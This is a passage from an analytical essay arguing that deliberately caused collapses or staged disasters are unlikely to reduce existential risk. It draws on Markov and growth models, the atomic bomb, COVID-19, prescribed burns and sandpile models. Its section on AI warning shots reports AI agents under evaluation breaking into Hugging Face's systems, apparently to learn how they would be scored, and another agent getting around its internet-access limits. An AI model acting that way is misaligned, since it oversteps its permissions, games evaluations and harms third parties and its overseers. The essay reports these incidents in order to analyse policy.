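The surviving books, machines and engineers that make recovery likely also bring dangerous technology back soon. A library with books on how to make antibiotics, for example, will probably have books on nuclear fission too. A disaster that kept dangerous technology away for a long time would have to destroy the things survivors need to recover. A defender of the setback argument therefore can't simply choose both a high R and a long delay, because whatever raises one tends to reduce the other.

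### More than one collapse

The break-even condition allows for only one recovery, but a civilization that has collapsed once could collapse again. Some writers on catastrophic risk have accounted for this with a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a fixed set of states with given probabilities. The states include extinction, bare survival, preindustrial life, industry and a "time of perils", when people can destroy their own civilization but have not yet settled other planets. They treat humanity as safe once it has settled other star systems.

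In the simplest version, the chances are the same on every round. Suppose that each time of perils has a 20% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, a 20% chance of ending in another collapse and a 60% chance of ending in lasting safety. Suppose also that a collapsed civilization has an 88.2% chance of returning to the time of perils, which is the product of R and s in the earlier example. Let V be the chance of eventually reaching safety from a time of perils. Humanity can get there directly, or it can collapse, return and have the same chance again:

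V = 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.882 × V

This gives V = 0.6 / (1 − 0.1764), or about 73%. Now suppose somebody deliberately causes a collapse, with a 1% chance of ending everything. Humanity's chance of eventual safety falls to 0.99 × 0.882 × 0.73, or about 64%. Other numbers would change the size of the loss, but in this version a deliberate collapse can never help, because it only adds obstacles before humanity faces the same chances again.

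In more elaborate versions, the chances change from round to round. The first civilization takes the richest ores and the shallowest coal, leaving later ones with what is harder to get. Some materials renew themselves or remain in the ruins, but some is lost each time people recycle them, and phosphorus for fertilizer might run short after two or three rounds. On these assumptions, each collapse leaves the next civilization with a worse chance than the last. The chances could also improve for a round or two if people who remembered a collapse handled dangerous technology more carefully. The modeler behind these versions guesses that, on some plausible assumptions, a catastrophe that left survivors could destroy nearly as much of the future's expected value as extinction would.

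These models are only as reliable as the probabilities people put into them, and nobody has observed a single round. They also include little political detail, so a global dictatorship that arose after a collapse, for example, would appear only as part of an average. Still, they are a useful check on the idea that a collapse removes the danger.

A defender might instead propose a much milder setback, such as a deep economic depression, from which recovery would be almost certain. That removes most of the harm in the formula, but also most of the benefit, because losing a few years is unlikely to change how dangerous the time of perils is. The setback would also make that period longer. If the chance of a major catastrophe is 0.2% a year during the time of perils, a depression that sets progress back by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that one strikes before humanity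 gets through.

### Wiser survivors, or more warlike ones

Because the second passage has to be much safer than the first, the setback argument depends heavily on what kind of people would attempt it. Wells expected survivors to rebuild more wisely. They would have seen what dangerous technology can do, and they might write prohibitions into their laws and religions before it came back. Probably the best reason to hope for a lower q2 is that they might also inherit the old civilization's safety research long before they could build anything that needed it.

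There are also reasons to expect the opposite. People who have lost relatives and fear hunger tend to seek protection, and they may accept harsh rulers who promise it. Groups that compete for scarce land have an incentive to rearm quickly, and a group that refuses to redevelop a weapon is vulnerable to any group that redevelops it. Later generations would also have to remember the lesson. If recovery took five hundred years, the people who next built dangerous machines would live about twenty generations after anyone who remembered the disaster.

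Some historical evidence suggests that collapse can be good for ordinary people. In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp argues that historians have mostly seen collapse from the viewpoint of the emperors, nobles and scribes who had the most to lose. Early states took grain and labor from farmers and gave them little in return, and when these states fell, many of their subjects were freed from taxes, debts or slavery. Skeletons from after the Bronze Age collapses suggest that people grew taller and healthier. Kemp finds that the most violent periods usually came when states and empires were rising.

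The evidence from skeletons is hard to interpret. In a 2019 study of the Roman Empire, Jongman and two colleagues found that people became shorter as the population grew and taller as it declined, but that other signs of well-being, including diet, improved as it grew and worsened as it declined. They suggest that crowding and long-distance trade spread disease, so people may have been taller after the empire shrank because they caught fewer infections, not because they had escaped exploitation. Kemp himself accepts that the fall of Rome was bad for many people who had come to depend on its markets.

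Even on the most favorable reading, this evidence concerns only how well people lived after a collapse, while the setback argument needs evidence that they later became more careful with dangerous technology. Iron weapons spread around the eastern Mediterranean in the centuries after the Bronze Age palaces fell, so at least that collapse did not end the search for better arms. The farmers who did well when a palace burned could usually feed themselves, but most people now depend on distant suppliers for food, fuel and medicine, and a collapse today would happen in a world with nuclear weapons. For reasons like these, Kemp concludes that a modern collapse would probably not be a liberation. He also fears that it could allow a new global empire to rise, perhaps as brutally as past empires did.

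### Growth models and total risk

Economists have approached the question from the other direction, by asking whether faster or slower progress makes an existential catastrophe more likely over the whole of the future. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the danger in any year depends only on the level of technology, A, and technology moves along a fixed path. The total risk is the yearly danger added up over all future years. It can also be added up over levels of technology, with the danger at each level multiplied by the time that humanity spends there:

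total risk = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly danger at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing at that level. If technology advances twice as fast through some range of levels, humanity spends half as long there and bears half the risk from that range. If progress stops at a level with any danger, the total risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

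This result depends on the danger eventually falling toward zero as technology advances. Otherwise, a catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology advances. The model gives no reason to expect such a fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second model in which a society can give up some consumption for safety. Aschenbrenner explains the idea more plainly in *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so the danger rises as it grows. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they shift spending toward safety and the danger falls.

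In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematical model, humanity's long-term survival depends heavily on a human preference, represented by γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and when γ is higher, it is worth less to the rich person. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Common estimates are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. They also assume that a society can reduce the danger by keeping its consumption constant and spending all of its new wealth on safety. Without this assumption, people could avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to nothing.

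With their illustrative numbers, the danger is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years forward would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The same numbers allow a rough calculation for a setback. If a shock returned the world to 1949, the first year of their simulation, and people lived through the same 75 years again, the repeated danger would lower the chance of survival by about two and a half percentage points. This estimate leaves out any risk from the shock itself and assumes that recovery is certain.

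In the model, q2 could also be higher because survivors would be poor, and a poor society does nothing for existential safety until its wealth passes a certain level. Survivors would have to go through the whole rising part of the curve again, and they would have strong reason to take risks to escape poverty.

The conclusions are less clear for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a third model in which the danger also depends on the speed of progress, raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, so speed does not affect the total risk. Faster progress is safer if ζ is less than 1, and slower progress is safer if ζ is more than 1. When the danger comes only from change, permanent stagnation is the safest course, but a setback followed by recovery does not produce it.

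A ζ above 1 gives the setback argument some support, because people rebuilding without cheap coal might advance slowly. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the accumulated risk, so a dangerous period that carried a 20% risk at the original speed would carry about 10.6%. That is a large improvement, but it is still above the 8.4% limit in the earlier example. To meet that limit, the survivors' descendants would have to go through the dangerous period at less than about two-fifths of the original speed, and competition among them would push them to go faster.

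Critics have questioned how far to rely on models like these. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, which examines an earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone, finds some common objections weak but others strong, and advises readers not to change their views much because of the paper. In that version, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects, but also that under some conditions no growth path would avoid a catastrophe. A reader in the discussion of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that if the danger is low now and will be very high at its peak, stopping growth might be better than continuing it. In the simplest model, a catastrophe would still come eventually, but perhaps only after many thousands of years, and someone who cares most about the next few centuries might reasonably accept that. The objection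 is weaker for a setback, because people who recover from one have to grow toward the same peak of danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy makes growth safer, but they assume that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly, and they cite other researchers who think real policy falls far short of this. They also give an example in which safety improves over time regardless of technological progress. In that case, faster progress can turn a survivable future into a certain catastrophe, because dangers grow faster than protections. A newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes more cautiously that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which leaves open whether the present rate is too fast.

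Their results also apply only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than changing the overall pace of research. A delay could also help if it held back the dangerous technology and let the protective work continue, as a negotiated slowdown might, but a general collapse would shut down the vaccine factories too.

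## Disaster as a warning

Even if a setback would not make humanity safer, a limited disaster might still help as a warning, by giving politicians a reason to act and rival countries a reason to cooperate. Disasters have had similar effects before. Less than two years after the *Titanic* sank in 1912, a conference of maritime countries agreed on rules about lifeboats and radio watches.

But the warning argument depends on a long series of reactions. People must notice the disaster, blame the right hazard for it, and want less of that hazard as a result. While people are still paying attention, governments must adopt a measure that works, and they must keep it after the attention fades. If the danger is worldwide, even governments that are hostile to each other must adopt it.

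### The atomic bomb as a lesson

In the summer of 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard urged other scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to oppose using them on Japan without warning. Edward Teller refused. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, a letter written about two weeks before the first nuclear test, Teller (1945) wrote that no agreement could outlaw any one weapon, and that humanity's slim chance of survival lay in abolishing war. He thought people would have to see what the scientists had made before they could believe that the next war would be fatal. For this purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing."

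The United States was already at war, and Teller treated the lesson as a further benefit of a bombing that others would decide on. He did not propose an attack for the sake of the lesson. He also denied that building the bomb gave scientists any right to a say in its use. He felt entitled to argue only for an end to secrecy, so that the public could judge the facts.

James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard and a senior adviser on the project, held a similar view. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, recalled in 1947 that one of Conant's main reasons for recommending the bomb's use was that nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war. Earlier, though, in September 1944, Conant and the engineer Vannevar Bush had urged Stimson to demonstrate the first bomb to the Japanese before using one against them, according to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper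 report. After the war Conant wanted an international agency to inspect uranium mines and direct the plants that processed the ore, a scheme he said held "great promise as a road to lasting peace", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns of Atom War*.

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck had argued that an attack would make such an agreement harder to reach. *The Franck Report* (Rabinowitch, 1945) accepted that a surprise bombing might save American lives. But the committee doubted that the world would trust a country that had built the bomb in secret and used it without warning to want it abolished (reprinted on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2011). It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. The committee did not think a demonstration would be enough by itself,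 and warned that without an effective agreement the arms race would begin no later than the morning after the demonstration.

Four physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the idea within days. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought military use might best further the cause of peace. They were concerned first with Japan's surrender, so their answer does not settle whether a demonstration could have warned the rest of the world. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, finds that the project's scientists put no technical effort into ending the war without bloodshed. Teller later wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to President Truman.

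The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and many others understood the warning at once. Literary Hub's *From Triumph to Terror* quotes Winston Churchill as saying that another world war would now mean "the destruction of all regulated life". But the policy Teller and Conant hoped for did not follow. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control the dangerous stages of nuclear work, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949. Teller became famous as the father of the hydrogen bomb, and by the mid-1980s the world's arsenals held about 70,000 warheads.

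This is what the Franck committee predicted, but it doesn't prove that the bombing caused the arms race. Stalin had started a bomb program during the war and had spies inside the American one, so he might well have continued after a demonstration. There is also some evidence that demonstrations are weak warnings. In July 1946, while diplomats were discussing the Baruch Plan, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in front of foreign observers, some of them Soviet. The tests did not save the plan, and William Laurence, the New York Times reporter who had covered the bomb from the start, thought they left the public less in awe of it than before. But the observers had already heard about Hiroshima, so the Bikini tests are poor evidence of how a first demonstration would have affected them.

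The best evidence for Teller's view is that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that moral revulsion restrained American leaders even in wars where they had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably contributed to that revulsion. A defender of the warning argument could also argue that if nobody had seen an atomic bomb destroy a city in 1945, some government might have bombed one in the 1950s with far more powerful weapons.

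It's hard to know how much the lesson of 1945 contributed to the restraint in using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains much of it, and campaigners spent decades building the taboo, helped by public alarm over fallout from tests. The taboo also leaves the weapons in place, so at best the lesson reduced the yearly risk of nuclear war but did not end it.

### When disasters change policy

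Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. The standard study is Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). He counts an event as potentially focusing if it is sudden and uncommon, if it does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and if the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. He used news coverage and testimony before congressional committees to compare how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and accidents at nuclear power plants.

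Birkland found that the results depended heavily on who was ready to use the attention. An organized community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for safer buildings and better research. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so after a storm Congress talked mainly about relief for the victims. Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills, and the main proposals were already in circulation when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The spill gave their supporters a chance to act, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

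These are familiar hazards in one country, and disasters that people already know how to study are probably the easiest to learn from. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, a post about artificial intelligence, makes a similar point about individuals. Its author took the first convincing talking computer as a sign that superhuman AI was coming, but only after years of working out what such a machine would imply. The author thinks other warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing.

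Fear can also move governments in the wrong direction. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised Americans in 1957, to show that institutions respond more readily to shocks than to forecasts. Sputnik harmed nobody, and the facts about Soviet science were already public, but by 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. However, Americans responded by trying to get ahead, in missiles as well as in science, so the case gives little support to the idea that a shock would make rivals slow down.

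A milder event may even reassure people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were much the same in each version, but the mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss, where only luck prevented failure. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. In further experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the odds.

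In later work on hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Those who thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen took fewer precautions afterwards, while those who thought of it as a disaster that almost happened took more. These were mostly choices by individuals about imagined situations, and a government with a safety agency might do better. The response to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is encouraging. Both sides believed they had nearly fought a nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though both arsenals kept growing.

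There is less systematic evidence on the kinds of disaster that could threaten humanity. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem examined 21 biosecurity events from around the world and found that people usually recognized the warning but rarely turned it into binding rules. They wrote the paper for a hackathon and it has not been peer-reviewed, so it is only a rough indication.

### The test of COVID-19

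COVID-19 was a strong test of the idea that a disaster leads people to prevent the next one. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on LessWrong, estimates that the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, at least seventy times the number killed at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It affected people in every country, including the politicians who would have to act, and many measures against another pandemic were cheap compared with the damage. The post lists stockpiles of protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and better air filtering in buildings. It finds that governments have done surprisingly little of this.

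In 2024, members of the World Health Organization amended the International Health Regulations, the main rules for reporting outbreaks, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted a new treaty, which WHO calls the world's first Pandemic Agreement. The agreement is not in force, and countries cannot sign it until WHO members settle an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), participating drug companies would give WHO rapid access to the equivalent of 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic.

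The common threat of the pandemic didn't unite countries for long. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and ended another two weeks of talks on 13 November without a final text, as Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) reports. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the outbreak began. Developing countries, the United States and the richer countries of Europe have conflicting interests in the terms. The United States has also rejected the amended regulations and, in January 2026, left WHO.

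Money for preparedness was also hard to protect. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), one contributor described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was dropped from President Biden's main spending bill during negotiations. The proposal had support inside the administration but too little among voters. Another contributor replied that Congress had still approved smaller sums. In August 2025, the US health department canceled 22 vaccine projects, worth almost half a billion dollars, that used mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines approved in the United States.

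Part of the trouble is that people never agreed on what caused the disaster. Even a very large disaster can leave its lesson in dispute when its origin is uncertain. Governments should restrict risky research if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but change how people farm and trade animals if it came from an animal market. Who is to blame also depends on the origin, and the Chinese and American governments accused each other.

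COVID-19 is only one case, and some governments heeded its warning more than others. A British contributor to the same discussion concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people had tried. Parts of the emergency response were also impressive, since companies produced effective vaccines in under a year. But the warning argument requires evidence that disasters improve prevention, and the results for prevention have been poor.

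### Warning shots in AI

People who worry about advanced AI often ask whether a *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event short of extinction, would come early enough to change course. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of a leading AI company considered the likely scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes Russell as saying that the executive expects governments to stay out until something like Chernobyl happens, and expects a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later if nothing does. In Russell's view, companies cannot stop on their own because investors would dismiss anyone who let competitors get ahead.

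Russell does not name the executive, so nobody else can check what the executive said or how seriously he meant it. As Russell reports it, the remark is a somewhat hopeful prediction, not a recommendation that anyone cause the disaster. It also depends on the belief that governments will do nothing without one.

Governments responded quickly to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September they had agreed on conventions about reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them, although a convention on the safety of the plants themselves took until 1994. Conditions for agreement were unusually favorable because the cause was soon clear, radiation had crossed borders, and the world had only a few hundred power reactors, all in known locations. The accident also turned many people against nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and air pollution from the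 coal and gas that replaced nuclear plants in some countries has probably killed people.

In a 2022 post, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a warning would do much. After COVID-19 he had advised people to seek a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He saw this as practice for AI, and as much easier, because few researchers wanted to do the work, they often relied on public money, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. Soares concluded that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" on pandemics and that anyone who expects governments to behave better over AI must explain why.

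Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that COVID-19 was a single example. He thought some hope remained, perhaps 10%, because governments are large and inconsistent and may handle a hard problem well after failing at an easier one. Others pointed out that governments had prepared computers for the year 2000, tracked dangerous asteroids, and paid to secure and dismantle weapons from the former Soviet Union, mostly without waiting for a disaster. Kaj Sotala recalled the futurist Anders Sandberg's summary that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". That fits chemical weapons, which had lost much of their military value, and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, which had good substitutes. The pattern is less encouraging for AI, which many companies and governments want badly.

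One of Soares's examples has become weaker since May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order was a limited response, as it applied to only one country's funding, came five years after the pandemic began, and was motivated largely by a disputed belief that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. Several replies also questioned Soares's assumption that a warning must work through governments. It might instead lead AI companies to adopt particular safety methods, or more researchers to work on them.

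*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets out what an event would need in order to change policy. Among other things, it must surprise people, happen suddenly, and make them blame AI and turn against its development. The post finds that likely disasters fail to meet at least one condition. If someone used AI to help create a pandemic, investigators might never find out, since even the origin of the 1918 influenza is still uncertain. Doctors would also be using AI to look for a cure, which could keep people from turning against it. A cyberattack on an essential service would be easier to notice. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline, and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for gasoline. But people frightened by an AI-assisted attack might buy more AI for defense, just as fear of Sputnik increased demand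 for space technology.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* is more hopeful that a warning would come in time. It argues that early writers on AI were too quick to assume that no public failure would come before a catastrophe, and that people should plan now how to respond to such a failure. Planning is sensible whichever side is right about the odds, and it fits Birkland's finding that disasters mostly help people who already have a proposal.

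Events in 2026 provided a partial test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Gardels, this made a theoretical worry real. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had halted some outside tests after incidents with its own models. In September, another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing training of its most capable models. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

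Companies changed their behavior within weeks of incidents that caused far less harm than Chernobyl, which is evidence against the view that only mass death gets attention. However, the pauses were mostly short or reversible, and it is hard to separate the incidents' effect on politicians from the effect of warnings that company heads were giving at the same time.

Nobody staged these incidents to warn anyone, which makes them more informative, because they showed what the systems did when nobody had asked for a frightening example. METR, a group that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

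### Why a staged disaster is a poor warning

An accident is evidence of danger because accidents happen more often where the danger is greater. Suppose people think an industry is equally likely to be careless or careful. A careless industry has a 10% chance of a serious accident in the next ten years, and a careful one has a 1% chance. If an accident happens, they should be about 91% confident that the industry is careless, because the accident was ten times as likely in that case. But if a saboteur was going to cause the accident either way, it was equally likely in both cases, so anyone who knows this learns that saboteurs can do damage but should stay at 50% on whether the industry is careless.

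Someone who stages a disaster can therefore teach people how likely accidents are only by deceiving them. If people suspect staging, real accidents also become weaker evidence. Suppose people believe there is a 10% chance in any decade that an activist will secretly stage an accident that looks genuine. The chance of seeing at least one apparent accident is then 19% if the industry is careless and 10.9% if it is careful. An apparent accident should raise their confidence that the industry is careless to only about 64%, instead of 91%. Honest critics of the industry would also have to answer the suspicion that one of their friends was responsible.

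Secrecy is hard to maintain after a disaster, because many people have a strong interest in finding out who caused it. A real conspirator could not count on the silence in the graphic novel *Watchmen*, where a staged catastrophe unites the world and nearly everyone who learns the truth agrees to keep quiet. If the perpetrator admits responsibility at once, the public sees a crime instead of a warning. Kaczynski's bombs got his manifesto into the Washington Post in 1995, but the US government caught and imprisoned him, and no country gave up industrial technology.

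Even when an attack leads to large changes, they may have little to do with the hazard that the attacker used. One of the replies to Soares mentions the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a case of strong government action. After those attacks, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors. The United States also fought the group responsible in Afghanistan, and then invaded Iraq, which had not taken part. A government that finds out who caused a disaster will usually go after them first, and has less reason to ask whether the technology is too dangerous to keep.

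The nearest real case of a deliberate warning may be the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, and suggested that he wanted to create demand for a troubled vaccine program. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone did not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right about him, he got much of what he wanted, because federal spending on defense against biological attack rose severalfold. As a result, many more laboratories and people began to work with dangerous germs. In Shovelain and Turchin's model, risk rises with the number of groups that could cause a catastrophe, so this response may have added to the danger.

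Even a staged disaster could teach people how bad such an event would be, as Hiroshima did. But there are often harmless ways to learn this. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Nobody was hurt, and within four years NASA had committed to finding 90% of the large asteroids that come near Earth. For AI, researchers can train an experimental copy of a system without one of the usual safety methods, keep it isolated, and publish what it does. Others can repeat the experiment, which they couldn't do with a disaster.

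Such demonstrations may not frighten people enough. The Bikini tests left people less impressed by the bomb, and the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were reassured by narrow escapes. Somebody trying to frighten governments into action with a mild disaster would have the same problem, and might respond by planning a bigger one. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people without producing a treaty that countries could sign, so it is hard to say how large a disaster would need to be.

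## Whether a small disaster stays small

A deliberate disaster can serve as a setback or a warning only if the people who start it can keep it from growing. People in some fields, of whom foresters have had the most practice, cause harm on purpose to prevent greater harm, and they usually manage to limit it.

### Fires that foresters light

Many dry pine forests in the western United States used to burn every few years. The flames stayed low, killed brush and young trees, and left most large trees alive. When firefighters put out fires like these, the brush remains as fuel, so a later fire burns hotter and is harder to stop. Researchers call this the fire suppression paradox.

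*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes a further effect that doesn't depend on extra fuel. Firefighters can easily put out a small fire on a mild day, but they often can't stop one in hot, windy weather, so the fires that get past them are mostly the worst ones. To measure this "suppression bias", the researchers simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, varying only how hard people fought them. With no suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area. Under maximum suppression they accounted for 91%, and the share of each fire that burned severely more than doubled. Suppression still reduced the total area burned. The pattern is similar for real fires. The US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1% make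 up 98% of the burned area, according to *The fire suppression bias*, a post about the study.

In *prescribed burning*, foresters burn a chosen area in suitable weather to use up the fuel. The Spokesman-Review's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes* reports on a study by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke, who used satellite images to follow California's wildfires over two decades. They estimate that burning an area today lowers the chance of an extreme wildfire there tomorrow by about 90%. Some protection can last for more than a decade, and it reaches land about three miles away. The benefit is clearest in conifer forests, while the evidence for shrubland is mixed.

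Most burned areas never need this protection. Conservation Gateway's *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* reports that only about 7% of prescribed burns in the United States meet a wildfire within ten years. Foresters burn about fourteen areas for each one that a wildfire reaches in that time. They can accept those odds because an ordinary burn does little harm. Nobody could justify causing fourteen deadly disasters for the one that would probably prove useful.

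Prescribed burns rarely escape. The Forest Service conducts about 4,500 a year, and about seven (0.16%) escape, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. ABC News' *Review of prescribed fires finds gaps in key areas* gives GAO's count for 2012 to 2021 as 43 escapes in 50,000 projects, about half that rate. KNPR (2024) reports that the causes included burn plans with inaccurate information, poor execution and too few staff.

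A low escape rate is a poor guide to how much damage escaped fires do. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* (Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025) covers 310 escapes between 1991 and 2020. Only three burned more than 5,000 acres, and the paper excludes them when comparing burned area by month because they would have distorted the results. Excluding them is sensible for choosing a safe month to burn, but those three fires are the most important ones for judging whether small disasters stay small.

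The worst recent case began with two burns in the Santa Fe National Forest in New Mexico. In January 2022, a crew burned piles of cut wood in Calf Canyon. The fire smoldered until April, then flared up again. On 6 April, another crew lit the Las Dispensas burn, which was supposed to cover about 1,200 acres. It escaped and became the Hermits Peak fire. The two fires merged on 22 April and burned more than 340,000 acres, nearly 300 times the area planned for Las Dispensas. They destroyed at least 160 homes and more than 900 other structures. The combined fire was the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history.

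The Forest Service found that the Las Dispensas crew had largely followed an approved plan, but that the vegetation was much drier than they had realized. The agency then suspended prescribed burning across the country for 90 days, which delayed work meant to prevent other wildfires. The disaster burned an area equal to more than a fifth of what the agency deliberately burns in a typical year. Two years later, GAO's *Forest Service* (2024) still found gaps in the agency's reforms, including its plans for staffing. Even so, the national record supports prescribed burning, because thousands of other burns went as planned and the wildfires they help prevent are so destructive.

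### Sandpiles

Physicists use a simple model of a sandpile to study how small disturbances lead to large ones. Grains of sand fall one at a time onto random squares of a grid, and each square can hold up to three. When a square receives a fourth grain, it topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbors. Some of the neighbors may then topple, and grains that reach the edge fall off. After a while, the next grain may do nothing or start an avalanche of almost any size. The pile reaches this condition without anyone adjusting it, a property physicists call *self-organized criticality*. They have used the model to think about earthquakes, forest fires and financial crashes.

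*Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (Cajueiro and Andrade, 2013) shows that triggering small avalanches in such a model can prevent large ones. The paper uses a simpler pile in which sand moves only downhill. A controller scans part of the pile and uses a copy of that part to test what would happen if a grain landed on each square. If the test produces an avalanche of at least four topplings, the controller empties the square in the real pile before a grain can land there. This made large avalanches much rarer. A controller that set off loaded squares at random did far worse.

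Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, found a limit to what this kind of control can achieve. One grain enters their model each round, so in the long run one grain per round must also leave. Each toppling moves three grains, and in one of their examples each moving grain has a 5% chance of disappearing. The average number of topplings per round must therefore be

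1 / (3 × 0.05) ≈ 6.7

whatever the controller does. Triggering avalanches more often replaces a few large ones with many small ones, and preventing them wherever possible makes the largest ones more common. Triggering is worthwhile only if one large avalanche does more harm than many small ones that add up to the same size.

Extinction would meet that condition, since it would do far more harm than many smaller disasters with the same total number of deaths. But Cajueiro and Andrade's controller has to keep triggering avalanches for as long as sand keeps falling. With a threshold of four topplings, it intervened about once every three time steps. Setting off one avalanche and then stopping would make little difference in the long run, so the model does not support causing a single deliberate disaster.

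Control also requires a great deal of information. Cajueiro and Andrade's controller can inspect any square in its region, has the exact rules, and can run unlimited tests without moving a real grain, whereas nobody has a copy of civilization on which to test disasters. Even for the pile, finding the best possible strategy is very hard. In another paper on the same downhill pile, the two researchers could calculate it only for a four-by-four grid. Each square holds either one grain or none, so that grid has 65,536 possible arrangements, and a ten-by-ten grid has more than 10^30.

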